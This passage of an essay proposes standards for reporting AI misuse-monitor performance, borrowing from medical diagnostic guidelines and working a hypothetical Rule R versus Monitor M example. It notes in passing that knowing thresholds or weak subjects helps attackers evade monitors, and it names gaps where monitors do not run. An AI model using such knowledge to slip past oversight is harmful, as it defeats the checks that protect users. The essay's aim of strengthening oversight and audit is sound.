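A report should start by defining the region and the harm. The company should fix both definitions before it sees the results, because otherwise it could redraw the region to fit the monitor's successes or count every blocked dual-use question as a catch. STARD similarly requires researchers to distinguish cut-offs they chose in advance from those they chose after exploring the data.

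The company should give the number of flags in each region and at each stage, so that nobody mistakes a low overall rate for a low rate in every field. Studies that follow STARD include a diagram of how patients moved through the study for much the same reason. The counts should also show where the monitor did not run. For example, OpenAI does not apply its behavioural monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, a programming interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. A test set can't reveal a gap in deployment, because the classifier may work perfectly on the test while some real traffic never reaches it.

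A report should give both recall and precision, because a monitor can get perfect recall by flagging everything and perfect precision by flagging only one obvious case. Each figure needs a confidence interval. STARD, the reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, also requires confidence intervals, along with the full table of test results against true diagnoses. A company has to estimate how much misuse its monitor missed, so it should also explain how it made that estimate.

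The next item to report is how region-wide flagging would have done on the same data. Calculating this takes almost no work, and it prevents a company from presenting a monitor's knowledge of the topic as skill. Neither medical checklist requires this comparison. The closest item is in TRIPOD+AI, which lists clinical utility among the ways to evaluate a model. Researchers often measure clinical utility with net benefit, and when they do, they compare the model with treating everyone.

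A monitor can beat region-wide flagging by finding a smaller, riskier region and flagging all of it. The report therefore also needs to measure how well the monitor separates harmful from harmless cases inside the region, preferably on matched pairs. Under STARD, researchers describe what other conditions the patients without the disease had, because a cancer test that is accurate for healthy students might still fail on patients with benign lumps. Similarly, a monitor that lets through biology homework might still flag every virologist.

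Audits of unflagged cases prevent a company from treating a missing flag as evidence that a conversation was harmless. The report should state how many cases the company sampled, how it chose them and what the auditors found, even if they found nothing.

The company should also report what it did in response to flags and how many appeals it upheld. This guards against claims that a monitor prevented harm when nobody acted on the flag, and it gives some idea of the burden on harmless users. STARD includes a comparable item on harm from the tests themselves. Upheld appeals don't give a false positive rate, because many people who get a slightly worse answer will never appeal.

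Finally, the report should date every threshold change and give its effect on flags and catches. If a company lowers the threshold and catches more misuse, the monitor has not necessarily become better at recognising it. Changes to the policy or the region can have the same effect, so the report should record those too. TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting the results of any model update. Thresholds can also differ between users. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk, so a single figure for Astra could combine results from two different policies.

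### The standard applied to Rule R and Monitor M

The table shows these items for the hypothetical service, using invented audits and appeals. The bracketed ranges are 95% intervals, which treat the period's 50 cases as a sample of the misuse the service will face.

| Item | Rule R | Monitor M |
|---|---|---|
| Region and harm | Biology, with 2% of traffic and 90% of expected misuse; only real misuse counts as harm | Same |
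| Flags by region and stage | All 200,000 biology conversations, none elsewhere; one stage | 4,000 biology conversations (2%), none elsewhere; one stage |
| Recall over all traffic | 90% (79% to 96%) | 72% (58% to 83%) |
| Precision | 0.0225% (0.017% to 0.030%) | 0.9% (0.65% to 1.2%) |
| Region-wide flagging on the same data | Identical | Nine more catches, 50 times as many flags |
| Discrimination inside biology | 0 points | 78 points (64 to 87); 50 points on 100 matched pairs |
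| Audit of 3,000 unflagged conversations outside biology | No misuse found; up to 9,800 misses possible | Same |
| Audit of 3,000 unflagged conversations in biology | None to audit | No misuse found; up to 196 misses possible |
| Actions | 200,000 switches to a weaker model | 4,000 switches to a weaker model |
| Appeals | 2,000, of which 1,900 upheld | 40, of which 38 upheld |
| Threshold changes | None | None; in a test, a lower threshold gave 20,000 flags and 42 catches |

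Rule R appears to catch more misuse than Monitor M, even though their recall intervals overlap. Both were tested on the same cases, and Rule R caught everything that Monitor M caught and nine more. If each monitor were equally likely to catch a case that only one of them caught, the same monitor would catch all nine only about once in 256 times. A company that compares monitors should therefore report how many cases each caught that the other missed, as well as each monitor's recall interval.

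The appeals also show a problem with the service's reviewers, who rejected 100 of the 2,000 appeals. A typical set of 2,000 Rule R flags would include less than one case of misuse, so nearly all those rejections were wrong unless people who misuse the service are far more likely to appeal than everyone else. Readers need the precision figure to see this, because upholding 95% of appeals might otherwise look generous.

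A real service would have to estimate the amount of misuse, so its interval for recall would usually be much wider. Rule R's zero for discrimination would still be reliable, because anyone can check from the flag counts that it flagged the whole region.

### What to publish and what to show an auditor

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. An attacker who knew the exact threshold, or which subjects the monitor handled worst, could choose requests to evade it. The UK institute's quick success suggests that inside information helps, although nobody reports how long the same testers would have taken without it. Publishing conversations could expose users, and so could a small enough count. If a company reported one confirmed case in a narrow field in a small country, the user's colleagues might guess who it was.

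These reasons apply much less to summary figures. OpenAI already publishes recall by field, so attackers can see that the monitor missed about a fifth of a hard cybersecurity test. A false positive rate would be less useful to attackers than these recall figures, and it would help biologists and programmers decide whether they can rely on the product. Attackers can also learn roughly where a boundary lies by sending requests and seeing which get through.

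Most items can therefore be divided between a public summary and details for an auditor.

| Item | Public | Auditor only |
|---|---|---|
| Region and harm | Definitions and share of traffic | Exact policy wording and dangerous subtopics |
| Flags | Counts by region and stage | Counts by classifier and subtopic |
| Recall and precision | Figures, intervals and how the company chose the cases | The cases, especially those the monitor missed |
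| Region-wide flagging | Full result | The underlying data |
| Discrimination | Score and number of pairs | The pairs |
| Audits | Sample sizes, method and number of cases found | The conversations, without users' names |
| Actions and appeals | Totals, with very small counts grouped | Individual decisions |
| Threshold changes | Dates and effects | Threshold values |

Privacy rules can limit what even an auditor sees. OpenAI has agreed to keep no data from some customers, and it says it therefore can't always explain in detail why its behavioural monitor stopped a conversation. Someone who appeals such a decision may have to supply the evidence.

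An auditor also needs access to more than the company's own summary. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they run wherever the company uses its agents internally and that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. An evaluator could check the first claim against a list of the company's systems and the second with planted cases. A good result on one would not make up for a bad result on the other, because even an excellent monitor can't detect anything in a system where it isn't running.

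Readers still have to know whether the details they can't see support the public figures. METR has handled this by stating how much its conclusions depend on evidence that companies redacted. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Someone who audits a monitor should have the same right, including the right to report that the withheld cases make the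 monitor look worse.
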